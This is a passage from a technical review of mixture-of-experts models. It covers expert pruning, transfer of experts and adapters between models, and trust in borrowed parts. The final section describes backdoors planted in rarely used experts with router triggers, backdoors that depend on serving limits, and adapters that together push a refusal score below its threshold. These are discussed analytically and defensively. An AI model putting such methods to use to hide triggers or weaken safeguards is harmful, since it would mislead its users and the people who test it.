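Their tests support the argument on writing tasks. When they removed half the experts of Qwen3-30B, a model with 128 experts per layer, its average score on code generation fell from 55.8 to 54.1 per cent with REAP, but to 39.7 and 36.4 with two merging methods. On multiple-choice questions, the better merging method scored 54.2 and REAP 50.3, both far below the unpruned model's 72.1.

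An independent comparison, *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026), reached the same conclusion with REAM, a newer merging method that does not add gate weights. It tested REAP and REAM on five tasks from the products of Hostinger, the web-hosting company where the researchers work, including writing marketing emails in HTML. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in 2. With the number of experts cut by a quarter, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6 per cent of its quality on the writing tasks under REAP and 62.5 per cent under REAM. Since REAM avoids the flaw in the derivation, something else must explain much of this gap. The researchers compressed each model only once and used their own adaptation of REAM's code. REAM's developers had reported a small lead for their method at its best calibration setting.

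The same tests show that the damage from pruning depends heavily on the task. After REAP deleted half the experts, Qwen3-30B kept only 70.3 per cent of its writing quality, and a second model, Nemotron, kept 42.8 per cent. Most of the damage to emails came from broken formats, such as invalid JSON or a layout too wide for a phone. Qwen3-30B's emails that passed the format checks were nearly as good as those it wrote before pruning.

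### Half the experts of two very large models

Lasby and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 160 experts per layer, and Kimi K2, two of the largest open-weight models of 2025. The table gives scores in per cent with half of the experts deleted and no retraining.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder, whole | REAP | Counting | Kimi K2, whole | REAP | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
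| SWE-Bench Verified | 54.0 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Tool use | 69.0 | 67.4 | 19.7 | 66.6 | 56.4 | 21.8 |
| Multiple choice | 75.0 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

On coding tests, both models did almost as well with half their experts as with all of them. Kimi K2's gain on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks the model to fix real software bugs, is probably noise, since the researchers ran these tests once. Both models did much worse under the counting rule. Kimi K2 scored zero on SWE-Bench even when the rule deleted only a quarter of its experts, so some rarely used experts must be indispensable.

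Lasby and colleagues call these results near-lossless for code generation, but the claim shouldn't be extended to other tasks. Kimi K2 lost almost 14 points on multiple-choice questions, and its score on tool use over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5 to 16.4. The calibration text also resembled the tests on which the models did best. It included programming exercises, calls to software tools and records of an AI agent repairing code. When the researchers calibrated smaller models on general web text, code generation collapsed, and several pruned models scored zero.

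### Calibration text decides what survives

*Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of the calibration text by deleting 30 per cent of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B several times, changing only that text. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model scored 71.3 per cent after calibration on REAP's standard mixture and 28.1 per cent after calibration on web text. On MBPP, a similar test, the version calibrated on web text did better, scoring 52.4 per cent against 14.8 per cent for the mixture. The choice of text clearly matters, but a score on one coding test is a poor guide to what a pruned model can do.

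The language of the calibration text can matter even more than its subject. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, pruned four models with REAP and asked the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in English and Lithuanian. After calibration on English text, deleting a quarter of the experts lowered scores by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian, so testing only in English would have made the pruning look harmless. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B fell from 94.3 to 93.3 per cent in English and from 89.9 to 22.3 per cent in Lithuanian, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

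Calibration on Lithuanian text prevented most of the Lithuanian losses and never significantly reduced English comprehension. The two calibrations kept mostly the same experts, with an overlap of 90 to 94 per cent when the text came from the same kind of source, but the few differences accounted for much of the Lithuanian losses. The experts deleted after English calibration had received 20.2 per cent of the router's choices for Lithuanian text and 13.6 per cent of those for English. Lithuanian also depends on fewer experts in the last layers, where the eight busiest received 55 to 72 per cent of its choices, compared with 19 to 39 per cent for English.

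REAP's formula suggests how this happens. If an expert matters mainly for Lithuanian and the calibration text is English, its score is based on the English tokens that reach it, for which its gate weight is usually low. Rasymas and Kvedaras consider this the likely explanation but note that their evidence is correlational. They did not restore the deleted experts to see whether Lithuanian recovered.

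### A Kimi K3 with three-quarters of its experts deleted

The most extreme public example is *Kimi-K3-REAP-224experts*, a version of Kimi K3 by the Hugging Face user runrunway. K3's licence allows modified copies, so this one is authorised. In each of the 92 MoE layers, runrunway kept the 224 of 896 experts with the highest REAP scores and copied their weights unchanged. This shrank the model from 1.56 terabytes to 475 gigabytes.

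These two sizes are enough to work out how much of the model the experts make up. Let $E$ be the size in gigabytes of all the experts the router can choose from, and $R$ the size of everything else, including the shared experts. Then

$$E+R=1560,\qquad \tfrac14E+R=475.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\tfrac34E=1085$, so $E$ is about 1,447 and $R$ about 113. The experts take up 93 per cent of the file.

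The dimensions that Moonshot AI publishes for K3 show that experts make up about 97 per cent of its weights. Each of the 82,432 experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, which gives 2.72 trillion weights in total. K3 stores these weights in 4 bits each, plus an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights. That averages 4.25 bits per weight, so the experts take up 1,446 gigabytes. Their share of the file is slightly smaller than their share of the weights because the other weights take up more space each.

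The pruned model has specific, repeatable faults. When runrunway asked it for a short story in Chinese, it wrote a heading and then repeated one character about 2,400 times, while its internal reasoning in English stayed coherent. The calibration text was more than 99 per cent English, mostly code and worked reasoning. According to runrunway, experts for other languages scored near zero and so were deleted first. That account needs some qualification because every expert received at least some calibration tokens. A better explanation, from the Lithuanian study, is that the experts needed for Chinese probably scored low on English tokens. No version of K3 calibrated on Chinese exists for comparison, and deleting so many experts might have damaged the model's Chinese regardless of the calibration text.

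runrunway ran no benchmark, so the model's quality in English is unknown. In informal use it wrote working code, but it also added statements that do nothing and sometimes damaged a file further while trying to repair it. The REAP scores suggest that the original model had few dispensable experts. The deleted three-quarters of the experts accounted for 61.8 per cent of the total score, so the average expert that runrunway kept scored less than twice as high as the average one deleted. Deleting only a quarter of the experts would have discarded 16.4 per cent of the total.

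In the card, the maker warns that it knows of no MoE model that still worked, without retraining, after losing more than half its experts. Lasby and colleagues cite one, a translation model that still worked with up to 80 per cent of its experts deleted, but translation is a much narrower job than K3's.

### Pruning as theft

Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Experts*, treat pruning as an attack. Their attacker has the weights of an MoE model and examples of one task, and wants to make a small model for that task without the owner's permission. The attacker runs the examples through the model, totals the router weight each expert receives, deletes the experts with the smallest totals, and fine-tunes the rest on a limited number of labelled examples.

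The attacker can reduce the labelling needed by using active learning, which means repeatedly asking for labels on the examples the pruned model is least certain about. The table gives the results for Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers used three tests from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary of a news article matches one written by a person.

| Version of Mixtral 8x7B | GLUE accuracy | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
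|---|---|---|
| All 8 experts | 86.1% | 36.7 |
| 4 experts | 83.7% | not given |
| 2 experts | 78.9% | 30.9 |
| 1 expert | 71.4% | 25.1 |
| 2 experts, fine-tuned with active learning | 83.9% | 34.8 |

The fine-tuning used 6,000 labelled examples for GLUE and 12,000 for the summaries. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen GLUE examples reached only 82.1 per cent. On this evidence, an attacker could delete three-quarters of the experts and lose about 2 points on the chosen task. As a defence, the researchers propose training experts to depend on one another.

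Guha Neogi and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and these results cast doubt on the measurements. The figures are scaled so that the whole of Mixtral 8x7B scores 100, and the score falls to 88.7 with four experts per layer, 79.4 with two and 65.3 with one. Lower perplexity is better, so a single expert per layer would predict text far better than the whole model, even though it does much worse on GLUE and on summaries. The researchers suggest that deleting experts may act as regularisation, which prevents a model from fitting its training data too closely, but that is very unlikely for a deletion this large with no retraining. If the scale instead measures how much ability the model retains, so that higher is better, the decline makes sense but the recovery results don't, because fine-tuning the two-expert model lowered its score from 79.4 to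 71.0. Neither reading fits both sets of figures, so the perplexity results are best ignored.

The two-expert model is also an odd test of an attack on modularity. Mixtral's router selects two experts for every token, so if each layer has only two left, the router always uses both and only sets the proportions in which the layer mixes them. The result is in effect a dense model with 12.9 billion weights, the same number that Mixtral uses for each token. With one expert, the attacker would also have to change the routing rule. Only in the four-expert version does the router still select among experts.

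Two missing comparisons make the recovery hard to interpret. Guha Neogi and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the complete model on the same 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning can repair a model, but it can also teach it the format of a test. The complete EMO model, which had lost no experts, more than doubled its score on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning. Guha Neogi and colleagues also do not fine-tune a small, freely available model on the same examples. If such a model did as well on GLUE, the attacker would have gained nothing by taking Mixtral.

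### Why some pruned models survive and others collapse

The GLUE result appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, in which an ordinary MoE became almost useless when they kept a quarter of its experts. Results from other work on Mixtral fall between these two. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) describes a search for the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's output, and reports a loss of about 7 points on general tests when four of eight experts are kept. The rows below are for models that were not retrained.

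| Work | Model | Experts kept | Test | Whole model | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasby and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | Code generation | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Lasby and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 50% | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| *Not All Experts are Equal* | Mixtral 8x7B | 50% | General tests | 67.6 | about 60 |
| Guha Neogi and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 50% | GLUE | 86.1 | 83.7 |
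| Guha Neogi and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | GLUE | 86.1 | 78.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary MoE, 14B | 25% | MMLU | 42.4 | about 32 |

The share of experts kept explains part of the difference. Most of the good results come from models that kept at least half. In the Lithuanian study, deleting half the experts instead of a quarter made average losses 2.4 to 6.9 times as large.

When models lose the same share of their experts, the task seems to matter most to how well they still perform. The three GLUE tests ask whether a film review is positive, whether a passage answers a question, and whether one sentence follows from another. The first two have two possible answers and the third has three, so guessing would score about 44 per cent on average. With two experts left, Mixtral kept 83 per cent of its advantage over guessing on these tests, while the ordinary MoE kept a little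 over 40 per cent of its advantage on MMLU. Judging the tone of a review takes little stored knowledge, whereas MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects. *MoE Pathfinder* (2025) reports a similar contrast within a single model. Reducing Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct from six experts to four lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 54.6 to 30.1 per cent, but only from 75.2 to 73.0 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

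Calibration matters too, but it can't explain this conflict, because Guha Neogi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ranked experts on text that matched the test. A mismatch between the calibration text and the test does help to explain why the pruned K3 fails in Chinese.

By retraining their model, Guha Neogi and colleagues recovered 5 of the 7.2 points it had lost. Fine-tuning did not restore Wang and colleagues' ordinary model, possibly because a few thousand examples can teach a model to classify sentences but can't replace knowledge of law or biology lost with the deleted experts.

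*EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that Mixtral spreads its work over its experts more evenly than the other models tested and loses accuracy sooner when software skips experts during use. A mild loss with only a quarter of its experts is therefore somewhat surprising. However, *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) reports that a search tailored to each task found pairs of Mixtral's experts that matched or beat the whole model on five datasets, while randomly chosen experts did poorly. A quarter of Mixtral's experts can thus plausibly handle a narrow task. None of this work shows that a quarter of an ordinary model's experts can replace the model in general use.

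### What pruning adds for someone who has the weights

The main benefit to a copier is that the pruned model is cheaper to run, chiefly because it needs less memory. The pruned K3 fits on four H200 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, while the original would need at least 12 just to hold its weights. Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs could make it easier to deploy models for malicious purposes.

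Deleting experts shrinks the file but doesn't reduce the computation per token, and a damaged model may write more tokens. In the Hostinger tests, 6 of 2,000 emails written by the full Qwen3-30B reached the length limit, compared with 102 after Rasymas and Kvedaras deleted half its experts with REAP.

A copier would try quantisation before pruning. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and it often saves more memory with less damage to the model. Lasby and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B scored 81.4 per cent on a set of coding tests at full precision. Storing the weights in 4 bits cut the file to a quarter of its size and lowered the score to 80.5. Deleting half the experts at full precision halved the size and lowered the score to 78.0. Pruning becomes useful when further quantisation would do too much damage. With 4-bit weights and half the experts deleted, the model took up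 an eighth of the original space and scored 77.6, while 2-bit weights at the same size scored 28.6. K3's experts are already in 4 bits, so pruning is one of the few ways left to shrink it.

Even then, a copier who wants general ability on modest hardware may do better with a free smaller model than with a heavily pruned copy of an ordinary MoE. In the trials by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary MoE cut to a quarter of its experts did worse than a dense model with only as many weights as the MoE uses per token.

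Pruning requires a model's weights and does not help anyone obtain them. Guha Neogi and colleagues consider an attacker who sees only the router's choices. Without the weights, that attacker could not prune or fine-tune the model, or even calculate REAP scores, which depend on the size of each expert's output. For a hosted model, the decisive step is stealing the weights, and pruning only affects what the thief can afford to do afterwards. For an open-weight model with a restrictive licence, anyone can already download the weights, so pruning the model to run on cheaper hardware increases the number of people able to break the licence's terms.

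## Transfer: moving experts, adapters and weights between models

Transfer means taking a part from one model, the donor, and using it in another, the recipient. Pruning leaves the remaining experts in the network they were trained in, but a transferred part has to work with layers it may never have been trained with. Its compatibility depends on its shape, on whether the two models come from the same base model and, for an expert, on the recipient's router.

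### What makes a part fit

An expert must take in and return vectors of the length the recipient model uses. Mixtral and Kimi K3 use vectors of different lengths, so no K3 expert can process a Mixtral vector. An adapter must match both dimensions of the weight matrix it modifies. Checking shapes takes seconds, but a part with the right shape may still be useless in the recipient model.

As with weight merging, moving an expert between models usually requires that the donor and recipient share a starting model. Without one, they represent the same thing with different numbers. Suppose model B is an exact copy of model A, except that the two numbers in every vector have swapped places. B works as well as A, since all its parts follow the new order. One of A's experts turns the vector $(a, b)$ into $(0, a)$, so for a token that A represents as $(3, 1)$ it returns $(0, 3)$. B represents that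 token as $(1, 3)$, and the right result in B is $(3, 0)$. If someone moves A's expert into B unchanged, it returns $(0, 1)$. Swapping the numbers before and after the expert would fix this example. Real models with separate origins differ in much more than the order of their numbers, and in general no exact translation exists.

An expert also needs a suitable row in the recipient's router matrix. Without one, the router sends the expert the wrong tokens or none. An adapter needs no such row because it acts on every token that passes through its matrix.

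*mergekit-moe* documents a free script that builds an MoE from several Mistral or Llama models of the same size. The script takes the attention weights from one model and the feed-forward networks from the others. Two of its three router settings produce a model that works without further training. The third sets the router weights randomly and is useful only if the model will be trained further.

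### Experts moved within one family

The German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting has moved experts between very large models. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined two descendants of DeepSeek's V3 model: R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and V3-0324, which answers more briefly. Both have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. In each of 58 layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts to run alongside one shared expert.

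The researchers mixed each pair of matching weight matrices in a fixed proportion, with $\lambda$ as R1's share:

$$W=(1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{V3-0324}}+\lambda\,W_{\text{R1}}.$$

Some trials mixed all the weights. Others mixed only the experts that the router chooses from and took everything else, including the router, from V3-0324. None of the mixtures was broken. Reasoning scores rose gradually with R1's share, but one behavior changed abruptly. R1, unlike V3-0324, ends its reasoning with a special marker. Mixtures usually wrote this marker when R1's share was 0.504 or higher, and generally did not when it was lower. A tiny change in the proportions can therefore change how a merged model behaves, so test results for one mixture may not hold for a slightly different one.

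The researchers then tried leaving out matrices that hardly differed between the parents. In an equal mixture, scores held steady even when the merge left out most of R1's shared-expert and attention weights. Scores fell only when the merge also left out more of R1's other experts. The researchers took this as a sign that those experts hold much of R1's reasoning ability.

The final model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, was built by putting all of R1's router-selected experts into V3-0324 without further training. It scored about as well as R1 while writing about 40 per cent fewer tokens. However, the score used to compare mixtures averaged only two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of conversation, and the paper acknowledges that its benchmarks are not comprehensive.

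More than 97 per cent of the Chimera's weights come from R1. The 634 billion parameters that are inactive for any one token belong to 248 of the 256 experts in each layer, so all 256 have about 654 billion. The Chimera shows that a complete set of experts can work with a sibling model's attention weights and router. The router probably still worked because each R1 expert and the V3-0324 expert it replaced descend from the same expert in V3. The Chimera does not show that a single expert can be moved alone, because all the experts in each layer were moved together.

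TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (July 2025) announced a successor with three parent models: R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528, an update of R1. The company says the new model is about 20 per cent faster than R1 and better on science and mathematics tests, though not quite as good as R1-0528. It also calls the model's consistent use of the reasoning markers a major improvement, which suggests that the first Chimera used them unreliably.

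TNG made none of the parent models and needed only their weight files. By late May 2025, the first Chimera was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day on one hosting platform, according to Klagges and colleagues. The licences allowed all this. DeepSeek released R1 (*LLMs4All*, 2025), R1-0528 (NVIDIA, 2025) and V3-0324 under the MIT License. OpenRouter's hosting page, *TNG* (2025), lists the first Chimera under the same licence for research and commercial use. In the model card, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, TNG Technology Consulting also asks users to follow the guidelines Microsoft wrote for its own modified version of R1.

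Other families have stricter terms. A merged model has to satisfy the licences of all its parents, so a company that combined two descendants of Kimi K3 would still be subject to K3's rule for large sellers of model access. If one parent came from MiniMax M2.7, the company could not sell the result without permission.

### Adapters on a later version of their base

Suppose a user has an adapter $BA$ for a matrix $W$, and the developer then trains the model further, so that the matrix becomes $W+\Delta$. A user who applies the old adapter gets

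$$(W+\Delta+BA)\,x',$$

where $x'$ is the vector that reaches this layer in the new version. The update and the adapter add up. The adapter should keep working if $x'$ still resembles the vectors it trained on and if the update does not undo its changes.

A study of new languages provides some evidence that this can work. Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, trained LoRA adapters to add Galician, Swahili and Urdu to pretrained models, without the models' original training data. Arithmetic on the weights then gave the adapted models strong instruction-following ability, although Kumar had no instruction data in those languages. The usual arithmetic is to add the difference between an instruction-trained version, $W_I$, and the base:

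$$W+BA+(W_I-W)=W_I+BA.$$

The right-hand side is the adapter applied to the instruction-trained version. If Kumar used this form, the adapters still worked on a version they had not been trained on. The choice of layers may have helped. Kumar put adapters only in some of the first and last layers, on the view that multilingual models translate in those layers and reason in English in the middle ones, which the adapters left unchanged.

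This case is favourable because the recipient model descends directly from the adapter's base model. A higher version number does not guarantee direct descent. Kimi K3 has more than twice as many experts per layer as K2, so adapters for K2's experts have no matching set of matrices in K3. If a developer trains a new generation from random weights, old adapters will fail even if every dimension stays the same.

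When an adapter does carry over, its user does not need the developer's help, but the base model's licence still applies.

### FlexOlmo: experts trained to be joined

TNG recombined models that nobody had designed to be combined. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, July 2025) instead trained experts so that they would fit together later. The researchers, many of them at the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to let organisations such as hospitals and banks contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. The method has five steps.

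1. The organisers train a dense public model on public text and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the feed-forward network in every layer, which gives the layer two identical experts. The owner freezes the public expert and the attention weights, and trains only the second expert on private data.
3. The owner also trains a router vector for the new expert. The public expert's vector stays fixed.
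4. The organisers put all the owners' experts side by side in each layer and stack their router vectors into one matrix. They need neither the private data nor any joint training.
5. If they wish, the organisers then tune the router on public text, including documents chosen because they resemble each owner's data.

Each expert learns to work with the frozen public model's expert and attention weights. Because these are the same for every expert, each one also learns indirectly to work with experts its owner has never seen.

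An owner's router vector starts as a summary of the data. A separate model, the embedder $\mathbf E$, turns each document $d$ in a sample $S_i$ into a vector, and the owner averages the results:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{d\in S_i}\mathbf E(d).$$

During training, each private expert competes only with the public one, so its scores may be too high when it also competes with other private experts. A negative bias added to every private expert's score is meant to offset this. In this example, the router picks two experts for a token from a mathematics text.

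| Expert | Score | Bias | Score with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | −1 | 3.9 |
| News | 3.6 | −1 | 2.6 |

The bias changes the router's choice from the mathematics and news experts to the mathematics and public experts. If the mathematics owner withdraws, the organisers delete that expert and its row, and the router then picks public and news.

### How well the joined model works

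The public model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The researchers then trained seven more experts on 50 billion tokens each, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The joined model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active when it uses four of its eight experts per token. These counts imply that each expert has about 4.25 billion weights. The seven data sets mostly stood in for private data and did not come from seven real organisations with records they could not share.

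Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41 per cent over the public model across 31 tasks, but their results table for those tasks shows the average score rising from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24 per cent. About half of that rise comes from mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2. The joined model uses nearly three times as many weights per token as the public model, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

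A fairer comparison is with an ordinary MoE trained on all the data at once. Shi and colleagues tested this in a smaller trial with four experts and 24 tasks. Given the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, the ordinary MoE averaged 46.3, against 47.8 for FlexOlmo. With twice the computation, enough to train on all the data, it reached 51.5, which suggests that keeping the data separate lowers performance modestly.

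In the same trial, the researchers removed parts of the method from a version without the optional router tuning. The results show how much the experts' training and the router matter.

| Version | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| No bias | 45.8 | 50.0 | 17.6 |
| Router vectors started from the public model's own vectors | 43.5 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
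| No training against the frozen public model | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |

Changing only the initial values of the router vectors cut the score on code by more than half. Omitting training against the public model removed about four-fifths of the average gain, even though all the experts had the same shape and came from the same starting model. The researchers explain that experts trained freely on their own data drift too far from one another and from the starting model.

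R1 and V3-0324 were also trained separately without a frozen reference, yet TNG's mixtures of them worked. The two models may have drifted apart less than the FlexOlmo experts did, because both were general-purpose versions of V3, while each FlexOlmo expert was trained on a single kind of text. The Chimera also took all its experts from one parent, so they had already been trained together.

### Experts from an unrelated family

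An expert from an unrelated family would be harder to transfer than any of these. FlexOlmo's public model and Mixtral both have 32 layers and use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so someone could put a Mixtral expert into each of FlexOlmo's layers, and the model would run with suitable software. But the two models have no common ancestor, so the experts would misread the vectors, as in the example of models A and B, and FlexOlmo's router would have no rows for deciding when to use them.

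Neither TNG nor Shi and colleagues tried moving an expert between unrelated models, so the evidence against it is indirect. If drift between siblings can erase most of FlexOlmo's gain, an unrelated expert is unlikely to work without substantial retraining. Methods meant to join models without training also have restrictions. Gensyn's *Stop Multitask Training. Just DUME* presents a way to combine dense models for different subjects into one MoE, but the models must all have the same architecture.

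Someone who wants to copy a skill from an unrelated model would probably do better to distil it, because distillation works even when the two models have different shapes.

### What leaving an expert out achieves

FlexOlmo lets data owners opt out after training by deleting the expert trained on their data. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. Deletion also removes the data's influence, because the private text trained only that expert and its router vector.

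The optional router tuning slightly weakens this guarantee. The researchers train a classifier on an owner's data to choose public documents that resemble it, then use those documents to help adjust every router vector. A strict owner could ask the organisers to skip the tuning or repeat it without those documents.

Removing the influence of some data also does not necessarily remove the related ability. The researchers filtered news out of the public model's training text, but the model still scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the complete FlexOlmo. An owner who withdraws a news archive can be confident that the model no longer draws on it, but the model will still write passable news.

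The opt-out works only if the people running the model honour it. A host can delete an expert for all its users, but someone who has downloaded the whole model can keep the expert. They can also pair it with the public model, as it was during training. An owner's expert is about 8.5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would be easy to copy and share.

### Sharing weights in place of data

An owner who shares an expert but keeps the documents may still reveal some of their text. Shi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 documents from the mathematics set. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it write 256 more, ten times per document. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt had a similarity to the original of at least 0.9, measured by how many characters differed.

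| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Dense model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| Model deliberately overtrained on the data, 100 passes | 60% |

The overtrained model's result shows that the test can detect memorised text. The public model's 0.1 per cent are presumably documents so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. FlexOlmo revealed less than half as much as the dense model, but its 0.7 per cent is still about 70 of the 10,000 documents. At the same rate, an owner with a million documents would expose about 7,000.

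The researchers consider these rates a likely upper bound for their data sets, because the mathematics set was the smallest and its expert was trained on the data three times instead of once. For other owners, the rate could exceed 0.7 per cent. The test measured the joined model, in which other experts also contribute to the answer. Someone with the weights could force the router to use the mathematics expert more heavily, and might recover more. Even a low average rate can include an owner's few sensitive records. However, an attacker using this method must already have the opening of each document.

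A small leak may be acceptable to a publisher whose articles are already on sale, but probably not to a hospital. Shi and colleagues advise owners of private or sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights, usually by adding noise during training. Each owner can decide separately whether to use it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how much it would reduce an expert's quality.

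Even without extracting the data, the recipient gets the ability that the expert learned from them. The router vector also roughly indicates what the data are about, since it began as an average of the documents.

### Adding and replacing experts

An owner may also want to add an expert to a finished model. TNG Technology Consulting's *Bring Your Own Expert! Extending MoE Models with New Domain Expertise* (November 2026) addresses this problem. Training on a new subject can damage the router and the existing experts. *LEGO* describes a remedy that steers text on the new subject towards the new experts and keeps the old experts' weights close to their previous values.

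*Nexus* (2025) sets the router's starting weights using summaries of each expert's training data, much as FlexOlmo does. When the researchers added an expert for a new subject with limited fine-tuning data, the model scored 18.8 per cent better, in relative terms, than the baseline. They hope that users will assemble their own MoE models from many dense ones. Such users would have to check the licence of every part and would need some assurance that nobody had poisoned it.

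Developers can also replace an expert. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that swapping an older code expert for one trained on newer data and with an extra training stage raised the model's code score by 16.5 points. A similar upgrade to the mathematics expert added 13.0 points. Scores in other subjects hardly changed in either case.

Separate experts save the most training when developers add subjects one at a time. Retraining the whole model on every subject after each addition takes 36 rounds of subject training for eight subjects (1 + 2 + … + 8). Training separate experts takes eight rounds, plus some retraining of the router after each addition. An outsider with the weights could swap experts in the same way, but would also have to retrain the router.

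## Trust: borrowed parts, concentrated safeguards and shared routing

Anyone who builds a model from other people's experts, adapters or weights has to trust parts they did not train. Modular models can also fail users when safeguards depend on a few experts, or when different users' requests compete for the same experts.

### Borrowed parts

Concern about borrowed parts predates today's language models. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, studied systems whose developers had reused a feature extractor, the part that turns an image or recording into a list of numbers for a classifier to label. Of 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016, 2,220 used at least one of five popular pretrained models. The attacker in the study could alter the extractor before the developers adopted it, but knew nothing about their classifier, their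 data or how they would tune the system. The attacker aimed to make the finished system mislabel one chosen input, such as the attacker's own photograph.

The attack worked in systems for face verification, speech recognition, skin cancer screening and steering a car. The face system misidentified the chosen photograph as a particular other person 97 per cent of the time. In speech recognition, accuracy on all other inputs changed by less than 0.2 per cent, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. In skin cancer screening, 73 per cent of the altered extractors worked against a variety of system designs.

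An extractor outputs only numbers, so a developer can't see a wrong label until they attach a classifier. Even then, testing the finished system would miss the fault unless the tests happened to include the input the attacker chose. Ji and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the size of the models, because an attacker with millions of weights to adjust can change the result for one input while barely affecting the others.

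*BadMoE* (2025) applies the idea to MoE language models. It describes a backdoor, which makes a model give a response the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and behave normally otherwise. According to *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and Li, 2026), the BadMoE attacker plants the backdoor in experts that a task hardly uses, and the trigger makes the router select them. Testing such an expert outside its model would reveal little, because the router would be missing.

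Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a trigger. If one prompt in ten million contained it, a test of 100,000 prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Deleting every rarely used expert as a precaution could cripple the model, as pruning by frequency of use did to Kimi K2.

A backdoor can also depend on how a host runs the model. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) presents one for image models that exploits limits on how many tokens each expert accepts. A buyer who tested the model without those limits might not find the backdoor. The paper argues that triggers which redirect the router are easier to detect, because they make the model compute in unusual ways.

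Adapters that are harmless on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request when some internal score is above 1, and the request scores 1.6. An adapter for writing fiction lowers the score by 0.4, and so does an adapter for giving short answers. With either adapter alone, the score is 1.2 and the model still refuses, but with both it is 0.8 and the model complies. This could happen by accident, or a dishonest adapter maker could cause it on purpose. A library of 20 adapters has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, which is too many to test.

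A merged model's behavior also depends on the proportions in which its parent models are mixed. As those proportions change, a refusal or a backdoor might appear or vanish as suddenly as the reasoning marker did in TNG's mixtures, so tests of the parent models don't reliably predict how the merged model will behave.

The best precaution is to test the assembled model with the adapters, proportions and serving settings its users will have, and repeat the tests whenever a part changes. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) suggests evaluating security along different routing paths as well as for the model as a whole. A token can take about $2\times10^{46}$ paths through Mixtral, so testers can only sample them, but they can make sure their prompts reach every expert. A signed model file also helps, but it shows only who published a part and that nobody has changed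 it since.

### Safeguards that depend on a few experts

Some MoE models rely on a small number of experts to refuse harmful requests, so damage to those experts weakens refusal. Someone who prunes a model to save memory might accidentally delete them because the calibration text contained nothing that the model would refuse.

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) proposes strengthening the shared experts, which the router cannot bypass, by attaching LoRA adapters to them. The router and all the other experts stay unchanged. The adapters contain 0.06 to 0.25 per cent as many weights as the whole model.

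The researchers train the adapters on 41,251 pairs of answers, each with a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe answer $y_u$ to the same prompt. They use direct preference optimisation, which minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_0(y_s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_u)}{\pi_0(y_u)}\right]\right).$$

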